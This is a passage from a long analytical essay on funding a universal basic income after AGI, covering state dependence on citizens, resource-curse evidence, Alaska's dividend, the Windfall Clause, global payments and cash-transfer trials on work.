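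They add that a country which taxed AI to pay for a UBI could fall behind its rivals. How far behind depends on how the payment is set. Suppose a generous country and a frugal one each own machines worth 100, which earn 20 per cent a year, and the frugal country reinvests everything. If the generous country gives its people a fifth of the earnings every year, the frugal one has almost twice as many machines after 20 years. If the generous country pays a fixed sum of 4 a year, the frugal one's lead is 24 per cent after 20 years and never exceeds 25 per cent. A government with dangerous rivals would therefore prefer a fixed payment, although the payment tied to capital income that Growiec and colleagues recommend would do much more for the people who receive it.

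Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone sets out to harm the public. They distinguish the control people exercise on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, from the influence they have because society depends on them. They think people underrate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

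They apply this idea to taxes, the security forces and the law. Governments that need tax revenue have to encourage people to study, work and invent. A government that orders its police to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, since they come from the same population. Armed drones would obey, and AI surveillance might stop the protest before it began. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to find out what their rights were. Elections could continue while politicians relied more and more on AI to tell them what to enact and how.

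Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistributing income through the state would make people more dependent on it at a time when it had less reason to listen to them. The state now relies on its citizens for tax revenue. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for money, and the state could use that against them.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax. An early law would give lasting protection only if repeal were difficult, for example because of a constitutional guarantee or because many people already relied on the money.

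These arguments are weakest when they assume a government wants only revenue. Politicians in a democracy need votes, and someone living on a universal income has as many votes as a millionaire. The danger to an established democracy therefore depends mainly on whether its elections would still decide what the government does. Drago and Laine seem to agree, since they name strong democratic institutions as one of the two main ways to escape the curse. The other is an economy that keeps human work at its centre, which AGI might make impossible.

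### The people whom rich countries already support

Trammell and Ho think the fear that governments will stop paying may be "too fatalistic". Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that prevents such payments from going on indefinitely. The rich put up with them, they explain, because the courts would catch any one of them who cheated on taxes. The other rich people in effect fund those courts, and each keeps doing so because the courts would catch them too if they stopped.

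Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories needed workers who could read and brought them together in cities, where they could organise strikes. A technology that made workers unnecessary could undo both.

Pensions are a poor guide to whether a basic income would keep being paid, because working people have their own reasons to defend pensions. If a government halved them, many workers would have to support their parents, and all could expect smaller pensions themselves. Pensioners can so count on the support of people who pay tax and could strike. Many pensioners also paid contributions for decades and regard the money as their own.

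After AGI, the same country might have 98 people living on a universal income and two who own the machines. The recipients would have 98 per cent of the votes, so no party could hope to win a fair election by promising to stop the payments. But they would have no taxes to withhold and no work to refuse, and the owners would never expect to need the income. The system of mutual enforcement that Trammell and Ho describe could fail if two owners agreed that neither would pay. The recipients would have more votes than pensioners have today but would lack the pensioners' allies, so the payments would be safe only while elections still decided who governed.

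The low cost of the payments is a better reason for optimism. In the earlier example of ten households, after output grew tenfold, doubling the income of the nine poorer households cost the owner about 5 per cent of capital income. Owners might decide that saving so little was not worth the risk of overthrowing a democracy. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften competition, but reply that neither rivalry nor greed stops at a certain level of wealth. They point out that tensions between countries have risen lately although the world has never been richer.

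### Norway and the Gulf

Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income such as oil money a rentier state. Norway is the hopeful example. Its government has put its oil income into a fund that it expected to be worth 20,500 billion kroner at the beginning of 2026, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It normally spends no more than 3 per cent of the fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. In May the Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) estimated this year's spending at 579 billion kroner, or 2.7 per cent of the fund. If paid out as cash, that would give every resident about 100,000 kroner, or roughly $10,000.

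Norway is nevertheless a weak test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because the Norwegian state still needs them. In the budget proposed in autumn 2025, taxes from the mainland economy cover about 72 per cent of spending outside the oil industry, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Norway also had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway's example.

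The Gulf monarchies paid generously without having to win elections. Oman's record does not fit the description in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which includes it among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources.

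| Deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman (children) | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infants) | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement in the 1960s and 1970s that wanted to overthrow them, and they used health care and schools to win over people who might have joined it. Oil money made this easier, since the rulers could pay for soldiers and schools at the same time. A worldwide comparison gave similar results. Fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the oil states that faced one than in those that did not. Rebels who only wanted their own region to secede did not have this effect.

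This finding supports the objection more than it supports the hopeful reply. Oman's rulers were generous because they could have lost power, and AI could let a future ruler spot a movement like that one early and defeat it without relying on soldiers who might change sides. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who buys people off can later return to repression. Eibl and Hertog give a reason why welfare might survive anyway. Governments find it hard to withdraw a benefit once people are used to it, because a cut gives opponents something to organise around.

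Saudi Arabia shows that such benefits can still shrink quickly. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government tripled its value-added tax to 15 per cent and ended a monthly allowance of about $270 for state employees, as the Baker Institute's *The 'New' Saudi Arabia, Where Taxes Triple and Benefits Get Cut* describes. It kept a separate payment for poorer Saudis, according to DW's *Riyadh slashes spending* (2020), but citizens could not vote on these decisions.

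### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the closest existing example of a democracy that pays its residents a share of income from a common asset. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save some of the state's oil money, and the state has paid a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The founders hoped that residents who received a dividend would want to protect the fund. For more than three decades, a formula based on the fund's investment results set the size of the dividend.

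In 2016 oil revenue had fallen and Alaska was short of money. The legislature approved about $1.36 billion for the dividend, in line with the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Each resident received $1,022, about half the expected amount, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued, and the court upheld the veto (Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but it also bars the state from reserving most revenue for a fixed purpose in advance. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend every year, and they can ignore the formula, which is still law.

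They have ignored the formula ever since. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). After inflation, that was the smallest payment since the dividend began (Juneau Empire, *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*). Paying the formula amount to the roughly 600,000 recipients would have cost at least $1.7 billion more.

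A shortage of money only partly explains this. In spring 2026 the war in Iran pushed the price of Alaskan oil above $100 a barrel, and the state expected hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue. The governor asked legislators to follow the formula. The House instead voted 21 to 19 for a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment, and put most of the extra money into schools, building projects and other programmes, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the $1,200 total.

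When Alaska's legislators cut the dividend, they spent the money on services that many residents use rather than enriching themselves. In recent years the fund has paid for half or more of what the state does. Voters also had some influence, because since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, including the high one of 2022, according to the Juneau Empire. But Alaskans never had to live on the dividend. A cut from $3,800 to $1,000 is an annoyance to someone with a wage but would be a disaster for someone with no other income.

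A family that depended on a universal income would need a stronger guarantee than a formula in an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment could require the payment and fix the share of revenue that funds it. The amendment would also make it harder to move money to schools or hospitals in an emergency, as Alaska's legislators wanted to do.

### Whether oil money weakens democracy

Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Michael Ross, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known defender of the claim that it does. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, spend freely and buy the army's loyalty, so fewer people demand a say in government.

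In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, which could explain why some became democracies and others did not. They followed individual countries over long periods, using data from 1800 onward. They found no link between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their results pointed to a "resource blessing".

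In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profit in poorer countries until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross agreed with Haber and Menaldo that most oil countries had become more democratic over time, but found that countries without oil had moved much further.

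*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) identified 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, but this overstates the effect because much of the world was becoming more democratic at the time. Relative to the trend among oil producers, the average country gained about 9 points on a 100-point democracy scale within 15 years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. This fits the idea that governments listen more when they need their citizens' money. With so few countries, though, other events may explain part of the change.

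The evidence is more reassuring about countries that are already democratic. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with similar countries that had none. The shocks usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where it was already strong. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics as resource-curse theory predicts.

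Even where elections continue, politicians can use the money to win them. Brazil shares oil royalties among its towns by a formula based on location, population and oil prices, so local politicians cannot influence how much their town gets. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election, chiefly where courts, auditors and other checks were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. A government that controlled everyone's income could win votes in a similar way. Alaska's dividends, which are larger in election years, are a milder, legal example.

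If AI money affects politics the way oil money does, the research suggests that citizens of established democracies have less to fear than citizens of dictatorships, who might lose their best chance of change. But every oil democracy still needed most of its people to work, pay tax and serve in its army, so none of these studies covered a country that could do without them. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, but finds good evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

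Oil became a stronger obstacle to democracy in the 1970s, when governments, instead of foreign companies, began to collect most of the profit. This is a problem for supporters of a universal income, because a state would have to collect much of the income from AI to pay everyone, through taxes or a public fund like the one in the Sanders bill. The government would then no longer depend on its taxpayers. Giving shares directly to citizens would reduce this risk, because the money would not pass through the treasury.

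### Whether owners need customers

Some people hope that owners will have to support a universal income out of self-interest, because they would ruin themselves if they let everyone else become poor. The futurist Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that workers are also consumers, and that robots do not buy anything. A rich person might buy a dozen cars but will not buy thousands. On this view, if nobody else can afford a car, the car factory closes, however few workers it needs.

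Ford is right about the car factory, but the owners of the rest of the economy could sell to one another. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 70 goes to households and 30 to new machines and buildings, roughly the American proportions. If wages then disappeared and a few owners received the whole 100, they might spend 10 on themselves and 90 on chips, robots, power stations and rockets. Total sales would still be 100, though car companies and supermarkets would shrink and builders of data centres would grow.

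Anton Korinek replies to Ford that demand does not have to come from ordinary people, because machines need energy, parts and more machines. His tax proposals with Lockwood already allow for an economy with this kind of demand. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of it in which GDP rises quickly while almost all activity serves AI systems. If people and machines then compete for the same land and energy, people could struggle to buy food even while the economy looks prosperous.

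Owners would still need a reason to keep building. Drago and Laine mention settling Mars, excavating the oceans, and staying secure in a dangerous world. Owners without such goals might produce less. Either way, they would not gain by paying the public to buy things, for the reason given earlier in answer to Robert Reich.

The argument that companies need customers is stronger during the transition, when layoffs can cut every company's sales, as *The AI Layoff Trap* describes. Supermarkets, phone companies and landlords would then want the government to support people's incomes, and they have influence over politicians. Drago and Laine expect most companies that sell to ordinary people to decline as their customers lose money. Supporters of a universal income would therefore have their strongest business allies early in the transition.

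### Objections from the left and the right

Critics on the left argue that cash payments would leave ownership unchanged. In their view, owners would still decide what to build, whom to hire and which candidates to fund, while the public would receive just enough to stay calm. Acemoglu expresses the same fear in his remark about bread and circuses, as does Mureithi in warning about powerful companies.

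Left-wing supporters of UBI reply that it would strengthen workers, because someone with a guaranteed income can refuse a bad job and hold out longer in a strike. This is a good reply while employers still need workers, but once machines can replace them, workers gain nothing by refusing a job. The reply therefore fails in the economy for which Musk and Amodei propose the payments.

Critics on the right worry that a universal income would make people dependent on the state. Oren Cass, an American conservative writer, argued in 2016 that it would make the government the provider for every family and weaken families' duty to support themselves. People can more easily avoid this dependence when jobs exist. If AGI removed them, people without property would depend on somebody with or without a universal income, and it would be more useful to ask whom they would depend on.

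An unconditional payment gives officials less power over any one person than means-tested aid does, but a government can add conditions later. Alaska denies its dividend to some people with criminal convictions, and in September 2026 its Permanent Fund Dividend Division created a way for people whose convictions had been overturned to ask about missed payments. A harsher government could deny payments to protesters, and the threat alone might keep people quiet if they have no other income.

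Both groups of critics therefore have reason to prefer ownership to cash, though the left usually wants public ownership and the right prefers private accounts. But shares are weak protection against a government that controls the courts and the police, since it can seize them as well as stop payments. There would still be records of who owned what, and seizing millions of people's property would probably provoke more anger than letting a payment rise more slowly than prices.

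### Polls, bans and voluntary promises

Voters have not been very keen on a universal income so far. In Switzerland in 2016, 77 per cent voted against introducing one. A 2018 Gallup survey for Northeastern University, which described UBI as help for workers displaced by AI, found Americans almost evenly divided, with 48 per cent in favour. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 45 per cent of Americans favoured a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen and 54 per cent opposed it, with most Democrats in favour and most Republicans against. All three results date from before ChatGPT, when few people expected to lose their jobs to AI, so they are weak evidence of how people would vote in a country with mass unemployment.

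Opponents have also acted against small experiments. In 2023 Arkansas banned its towns and counties from running guaranteed-income programmes, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed similar bans in 2024. In Texas the attorney general sued to stop Harris County, which includes Houston, from paying $500 a month to about 1,900 poor households, and the state's supreme court blocked the payments. These programmes were for people on low incomes, often in cities run by Democrats, so the bans are partly about party politics. But they also make it harder for some states to test a payment before they need one.

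American politicians have let a popular kind of payment lapse before. In the second half of 2021 the federal government sent most families with children $250 or $300 a month for each child. Congress did not renew the payments, and the child poverty rate, on the measure that counts government benefits, rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022. Most of the parents could vote, but Congress still did not restore the payments.

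AI companies could also promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded what any company has earned before. Signing would cost it almost nothing at the time, since such profits seem unlikely. Suppose a clause required a company to give away 1 per cent of its yearly profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20 per cent of any above that. If it earned $500 billion, it would give away $4 billion, about 50 cents for each person in the world. If it earned $5 trillion, it would give away $809 billion, or about $100 a person.

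A clause committing an AI company to share very large profits costs nothing to sign, but it becomes very expensive just as the company becomes powerful enough to resist it. A court could enforce the clause only if somebody had the right to sue and the company had not moved its profits elsewhere. No leading AI company had adopted such a clause by the time OpenAI abandoned the most similar promise in the industry.

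OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose mission is to make AGI benefit everyone. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that OpenAI was trying to remove the caps. It did so that October and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent of the company's shares. OpenAI argued that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many companies were competing.

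The change helps the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if OpenAI takes over much of the economy. Suppose, to invent a figure, that investors and staff could have received $500 billion in total before the limits applied. If the company eventually paid out $400 billion, the foundation would have got nothing under the old rules, and it gets $104 billion with its 26 per cent. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have got $9.5 trillion under the old rules and gets $2.6 trillion now. People would need a universal income in the second case, but the foundation has no duty to spend the money on one.

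## People in countries that do not own the machines

Altman's levy, the Sanders bill and Anthropic's staged plan would all pay people in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population (343 million of 8.2 billion people), according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). Most plans for a universal income are national because a government can tax only what is within its reach, and only its own citizens vote for it. But Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, find that market power in AI is concentrated in the United States and China, and nearly four-fifths of people live elsewhere. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the AI industry relies on insecure data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture the value.

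### Income that leaves the country

Growiec and colleagues allow for this in their model with two fractions. Foreigners own a fraction *ζₖ* of a country's physical capital and a fraction *ζₐ* of the AI it uses. Before taxes and transfers, the country's own people receive

(1 − *ζₖ*)*rK* + *wH* + (1 − *ζₐ*)*pAI*,

where *r* is what a unit of capital earns, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of AI services. Wages stay in the country. When automation turns wages into income from capital or AI, part of that income goes abroad.

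Suppose a country produces 100, and automation raises its output by half while cutting the workers' share from 60 to 10 per cent. Growiec and colleagues do not calculate the effect on government revenue, so the last two rows of the table add it, assuming the state collects 20 per cent of all the income it is able to tax.

| | Before, foreigners own a quarter of capital | After, foreigners own half | After, foreigners own four-fifths |
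|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Profits of local owners | 30 | 67.5 | 27 |
| Profits sent abroad | 10 | 67.5 | 108 |
| Income that stays | 90 | 82.5 | 42 |
| Revenue if the state taxes only residents | 18 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Revenue if it also taxes profits before they leave | 20 | 30 | 30 |

In the middle column, the economy is 50% larger than before, but its people have less income. Whether the state can still help them depends on the last row. A government can tax a foreign-owned robot factory in its territory, though the owner may threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Software that runs in a data centre abroad is harder to tax.

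The effect of foreign software on a country's income and tax revenue depends largely on its price. Suppose a locally owned bank pays its clerks $1 million a year, then replaces them with a foreign AI service. If the service costs $200,000, the bank's profits rise by $800,000, and a 30 per cent profits tax raises $240,000, which is $40,000 more than a 20 per cent tax on the clerks' wages did. If the AI company has no competitors and charges $900,000, the profits tax raises $30,000 and 90 per cent of what the clerks earned goes abroad.

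Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can reduce inequality within a country, because the local rich receive less. A government that watched only its Gini coefficient might therefore miss the loss of income to foreigners. In their equations, the effect on the population is the same whether the income goes to foreigners or to AI systems acting on their own account.

Income that residents earn from assets abroad would protect some countries. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund holds shares in companies around the world. Poor countries can rarely save enough to copy this. A fund that spends 3 per cent a year, as Norway's does, needs about $12,000 a person to pay everyone a dollar a day. That is twelve years' income in a country where the average is $1,000 a year.

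### Losing the exports and the tax base

Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz call exporting cheap manufactured goods the most successful development strategy of the past fifty years. South Korea rejected advice to concentrate on growing rice, and much of East Asia got richer by selling factory goods and then moving on to more complex ones. AI may close that route to countries that have not yet taken it. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

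In one model, rich countries own the capital, *K*, and a poor country has only labour, which it sells through its exports. World output is *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*), where *L* is the world's labour, so workers everywhere receive a fraction 1 − *α* of it. An innovation that lets machines do more of the work raises *α*. If the world has three units of capital per worker and *α* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, output rises by 25 per cent and the wage falls by 17 per cent. Wages are the poor country's only income, so its income falls by 17 per cent too.

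If capital per worker then grows by a further 36 per cent, the wage returns to its old level, because each worker has more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that workers gain in the long run if labour and capital are the only inputs. If production also needs land or minerals, and their supply is fixed, wages can stay lower for good. If machines can replace workers completely, the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. A poor country with cobalt or lithium might then do well, provided it kept the profits, which oil producers often failed to do before the 1970s. But an oil exporter could lose if AI helped everyone use less oil.

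A worker can lose a job to a machine on another continent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites estimates that poorer countries face less immediate automation than rich ones, but also have less of the infrastructure needed to gain from AI. Those estimates concern jobs that AI could take over within each country, so they do not cover the risk to someone in Bangladesh who sews shirts for export and competes with an automated factory in Ohio.

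Korinek and Stiglitz also relay an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that rich countries' limits on immigration encourage this kind of automation by keeping unskilled pay high, which makes machines worth inventing. Suppose a robot does an hour's sewing for $10. It saves money where workers earn $20 an hour but not where they earn $2. If sales in rich countries then bring the cost down to $1.50, it replaces workers in both places.

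A country that sells shirts to buy food could be in serious trouble, and its government would have little money to help. Many people in poor countries work informally, so the tax office has no record of their earnings. If average income is $1,000 a year and the state collects 15 per cent of it, the state has $150 a person for everything it does, while a payment of a dollar a day would cost $365 a person a year. Digital payments may help governments collect more, since a taxi app records fares that drivers once took in cash, but better tax collection could not close a gap that large. For now, Korinek and Stiglitz would rather see governments create jobs, for instance in building and health care, than pay a universal income.

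### What cheap AI could bring

Poor countries may nevertheless have the most to gain from cheap expertise, because they have so little of it. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a hopeful future in which people in remote villages get the same diagnoses and teaching as people in rich cities, and countries skip stages of development that took others decades. Korinek and Stiglitz see particular promise in farming, where software could tailor advice to the crop, soil and season, and online markets could help small farmers avoid middlemen. Farmers who export nothing could benefit in these ways without losing wages to foreign machines.

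A program on a phone might recognise a child's pneumonia cheaply, but the family still has to buy the antibiotic. Patents keep many newer drugs expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a different patent length for poor countries, arguing that inventors earn most of their money in rich ones.

For a country that does export, the result depends on which prices fall. Suppose it sells shirts for $500 million a year and spends $300 million on imported food and fuel and $200 million on imported medicines and machinery. Automation halves the price of shirts and cuts the price of medicines and machinery by 90 per cent. If food and fuel become only 10 per cent cheaper, the same imports cost $290 million and the shirts bring in $250 million, so the country can afford 86 per cent of them. It breaks even if food and fuel become about 23 per cent cheaper. The hopeful reply therefore depends largely on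 the price of food and energy, which could also rise if data centres and robots used a lot of power.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* contrasts its hopeful future with one in which AI companies bypass much of the poorer world rather than exploit it, because they need neither its workers nor its customers.

### A dollar a day for everyone

Paying 8.2 billion people a dollar a day would cost about $3.0 trillion a year. That is 2.4 per cent of world output in 2026, which the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts at about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. The fund expects world output, also at market exchange rates, to grow by 2.6 per cent in 2026, slightly more than the payment would cost.

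| | Yearly cost | Compared with foreign aid in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid in 2025 | $174 billion | 1 |
| A dollar a day for about 800 million people in extreme poverty | $292 billion | 1.7 times |
| A dollar a day for everyone | $3.0 trillion | 17 times |

The aid figure comes from the OECD (2026) and covers its main group of donor countries. Spread over everyone in the world, that aid would be about 6 cents per person per day. In 2025 it fell by 23 per cent after inflation, the largest drop on record, and went from 0.34 to 0.26 per cent of the donors' national income. Germany, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for 93 per cent of the decline, according to a later OECD brief (2026).

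If every country contributed 2.4 per cent of its output, those producing less than about $15,400 a person would gain. A country with an average income of $1,000 would pay in $24 a person and receive $365. The United States would pay about $630 billion more than its residents received, over 20 times the $29 billion it gave in aid in 2025.

A dollar a day would not replace a wage even in most poor countries, though the charity GiveDirectly has shown in western Kenya that small payments can reach remote villages for years. If AI made the world economy ten times as large, the same 2.4 per cent of output would pay everyone $10 a day. So cost is a much weaker objection to a worldwide payment than politics. Recipients of a national payment can vote against a party that wants to stop it, but most people who depended on a worldwide payment would have no vote in the countries that funded it. Recent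 cuts to aid suggest how easily those countries might withdraw.

### Proposals that cross borders

Korinek and Stiglitz say they would welcome a universal income that covered "all the citizens of the world equally". Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that a fully automated world would need a UBI run globally. Trammell and Patel's worldwide tax on capital could pay for one. But no international body can levy such a tax, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments concerned mainly with their own citizens would create one.

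Poor countries could instead tax foreign AI companies on their local sales, or base the companies' contributions to a public fund on those sales. Either approach needs less cooperation but raises little money where people are poor. Suppose a country has 100 million people with an average income of $1,000, and they spend 1 per cent of it on foreign AI. A 10 per cent tax on those sales raises $100 million a year, or $1 a person.

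Another method is to divide each company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula, so that it gains nothing by reporting its profits in a tax haven. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit a year, and a country of 100 million people has 1 per cent of its users but only 0.1 per cent of its sales. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the country would receive $25 million under a formula based on sales and $250 million under one based on users. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales may leave developing countries worse off. Even the larger sum is only $2.50 a person a year, so a worldwide payment would need money raised from customers and owners in rich countries.

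Governments have adopted parts of these ideas. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to set a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent and to let countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies with customers there. Many countries have introduced the minimum tax, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American corporate groups from its main rules. The treaty that would let customers' countries tax the largest companies' profits has never taken effect. Canada cancelled its own tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it, and poorer countries have less power to resist such pressure. Members of the United Nations are negotiating a tax convention that would cover digital services sold across borders, and aim to finish it in 2027.

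Companies have not promised much either. Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would share exceptional profits with the whole world, but the leading ones have not adopted it.

International meetings on AI in 2026 dealt mainly with rules and influence, and no international body has agreed to fund a worldwide income. In July a UN panel warned that AI could worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for accountability (The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026)). In Shanghai that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated the warning about inequality (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). By the end of September developing countries were asking for a greater role in writing the rules (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)).

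Korinek and Stiglitz think rich countries have a selfish reason to share the gains, because poorer countries that feel cheated may turn against the global trade that rich ones profit from. That reason would be weaker after AGI if rich countries no longer needed foreign workers. Countries with scarce minerals could still bargain, but those that mainly exported cheap labour would have little to withhold.

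## What cash payments do to people's willingness to work

Even in a country that could raise the money, a universal income might shrink the economy that funds it if enough people used the payments to stop working. Economists have tested this objection for decades by studying people who received cash.

### Two effects

An unconditional payment lets people work less and keep the same total income. Suppose a shop assistant earns $15 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, for $30,000. If the state starts sending $12,000 a year, the shop assistant can work 800 fewer hours and still have $30,000. Few people would cut back that far, because most would also like to buy more, but standard theory predicts that they will work somewhat less. Economists call this the income effect.

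The other change affects people on means-tested aid. Suppose someone without a job receives $12,000 a year in aid, which shrinks by 70 cents for every dollar earned. A part-time job paying $15,000 for 1,000 hours would leave that person with $1,500 of aid and $16,500 in total. The job would add only $4,500, or $4.50 an hour. If the $12,000 were unconditional, the same job would bring the total to $27,000, and each hour would add the full $15. Economists call people's response to this higher reward for work the substitution effect.

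A UBI's effect on work depends partly on what it replaces. If it replaces aid that people lose when they earn money, those people have a new reason to take a job, but people who receive no aid feel only the income effect. Cash can also help people work, for instance by paying for childcare or a car repair.

The four best-known tests differ in whom they paid and for how long.

| Place | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
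|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | $1,000 a month | Three years, from November 2020 | 1.4 fewer hours a week; 3.9 points fewer in work |
| Finland | 2,000 people on unemployment benefits | €560 a month, replacing a benefit of the same size | 2017 and 2018 | No clear change in the first year |
| Rural Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day | 12 years, from 2018 | No overall change after about two years |
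| Alaska | Nearly every resident | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Since 1982 | No overall change, but more part-time work |

### Finland tested the better reward for working

The Finnish experiment came close to isolating the substitution effect. Recipients got no more money than before while they were out of work, but they kept the payment if they found a job, and the state stopped requiring them to look for one. At a wage of €2,000 a month, taxes and lost benefits took 43 per cent of a recipient's pay instead of 66 per cent, so taking a job raised their income by €1,140 a month instead of €680.

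Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that recipients worked about as many days in the first year as the comparison group. In the second year they worked about six days more, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, so the payment may not explain the difference. VATT, the Finnish research institute where two of the three economists work, points out that no realistic nationwide policy could improve incentives to work as much as the experiment did.

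This disappointed people who hoped that a basic income would draw the unemployed into jobs. But most recipients kept using the employment services after attendance became voluntary, which weakens the argument that they need pressure to look for work. Many recipients were probably out of work for reasons that money does not change much, such as poor health or a lack of suitable vacancies nearby.

### The American trial tested the income effect

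Altman helped pay for the OpenResearch trial, which took place in the Dallas and Chicago areas. It enrolled 3,000 people and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, partly to keep them answering the surveys, and 96 per cent of participants answered the final one. Average household income was about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

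Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, which averaged 30.3 hours. Their partners cut back by roughly as much. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or job hunting. Recipients' periods out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison average of 7.8 months. The jobs they found were no better, and the results exclude a pay rise of more than 60 cents an hour, although supporters of cash had hoped that people who could afford to search for longer would find better jobs.

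The estimated effect on employment depends on the data source. Recipients were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have a job according to participants' own answers, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports to the state, which leave out most gig work. Combining the two sources gave 3.9 points. Vivalt and colleagues first reported a 2-point fall in employment and a loss of $1,500 a year in recipients' own income. They revised the income loss to $2,000 and then, in September 2025, to $1,800. Both revisions put the fall in employment at 3.9 points.

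The gap between the groups widened during the trial, then began to close near the end, when recipients were looking for work more actively. After the payments stopped, the gap in employers' reports was still fairly large, but smaller than before and no longer statistically significant. It is therefore unclear how many people who left work because of the payments later returned.

### From hours to dollars

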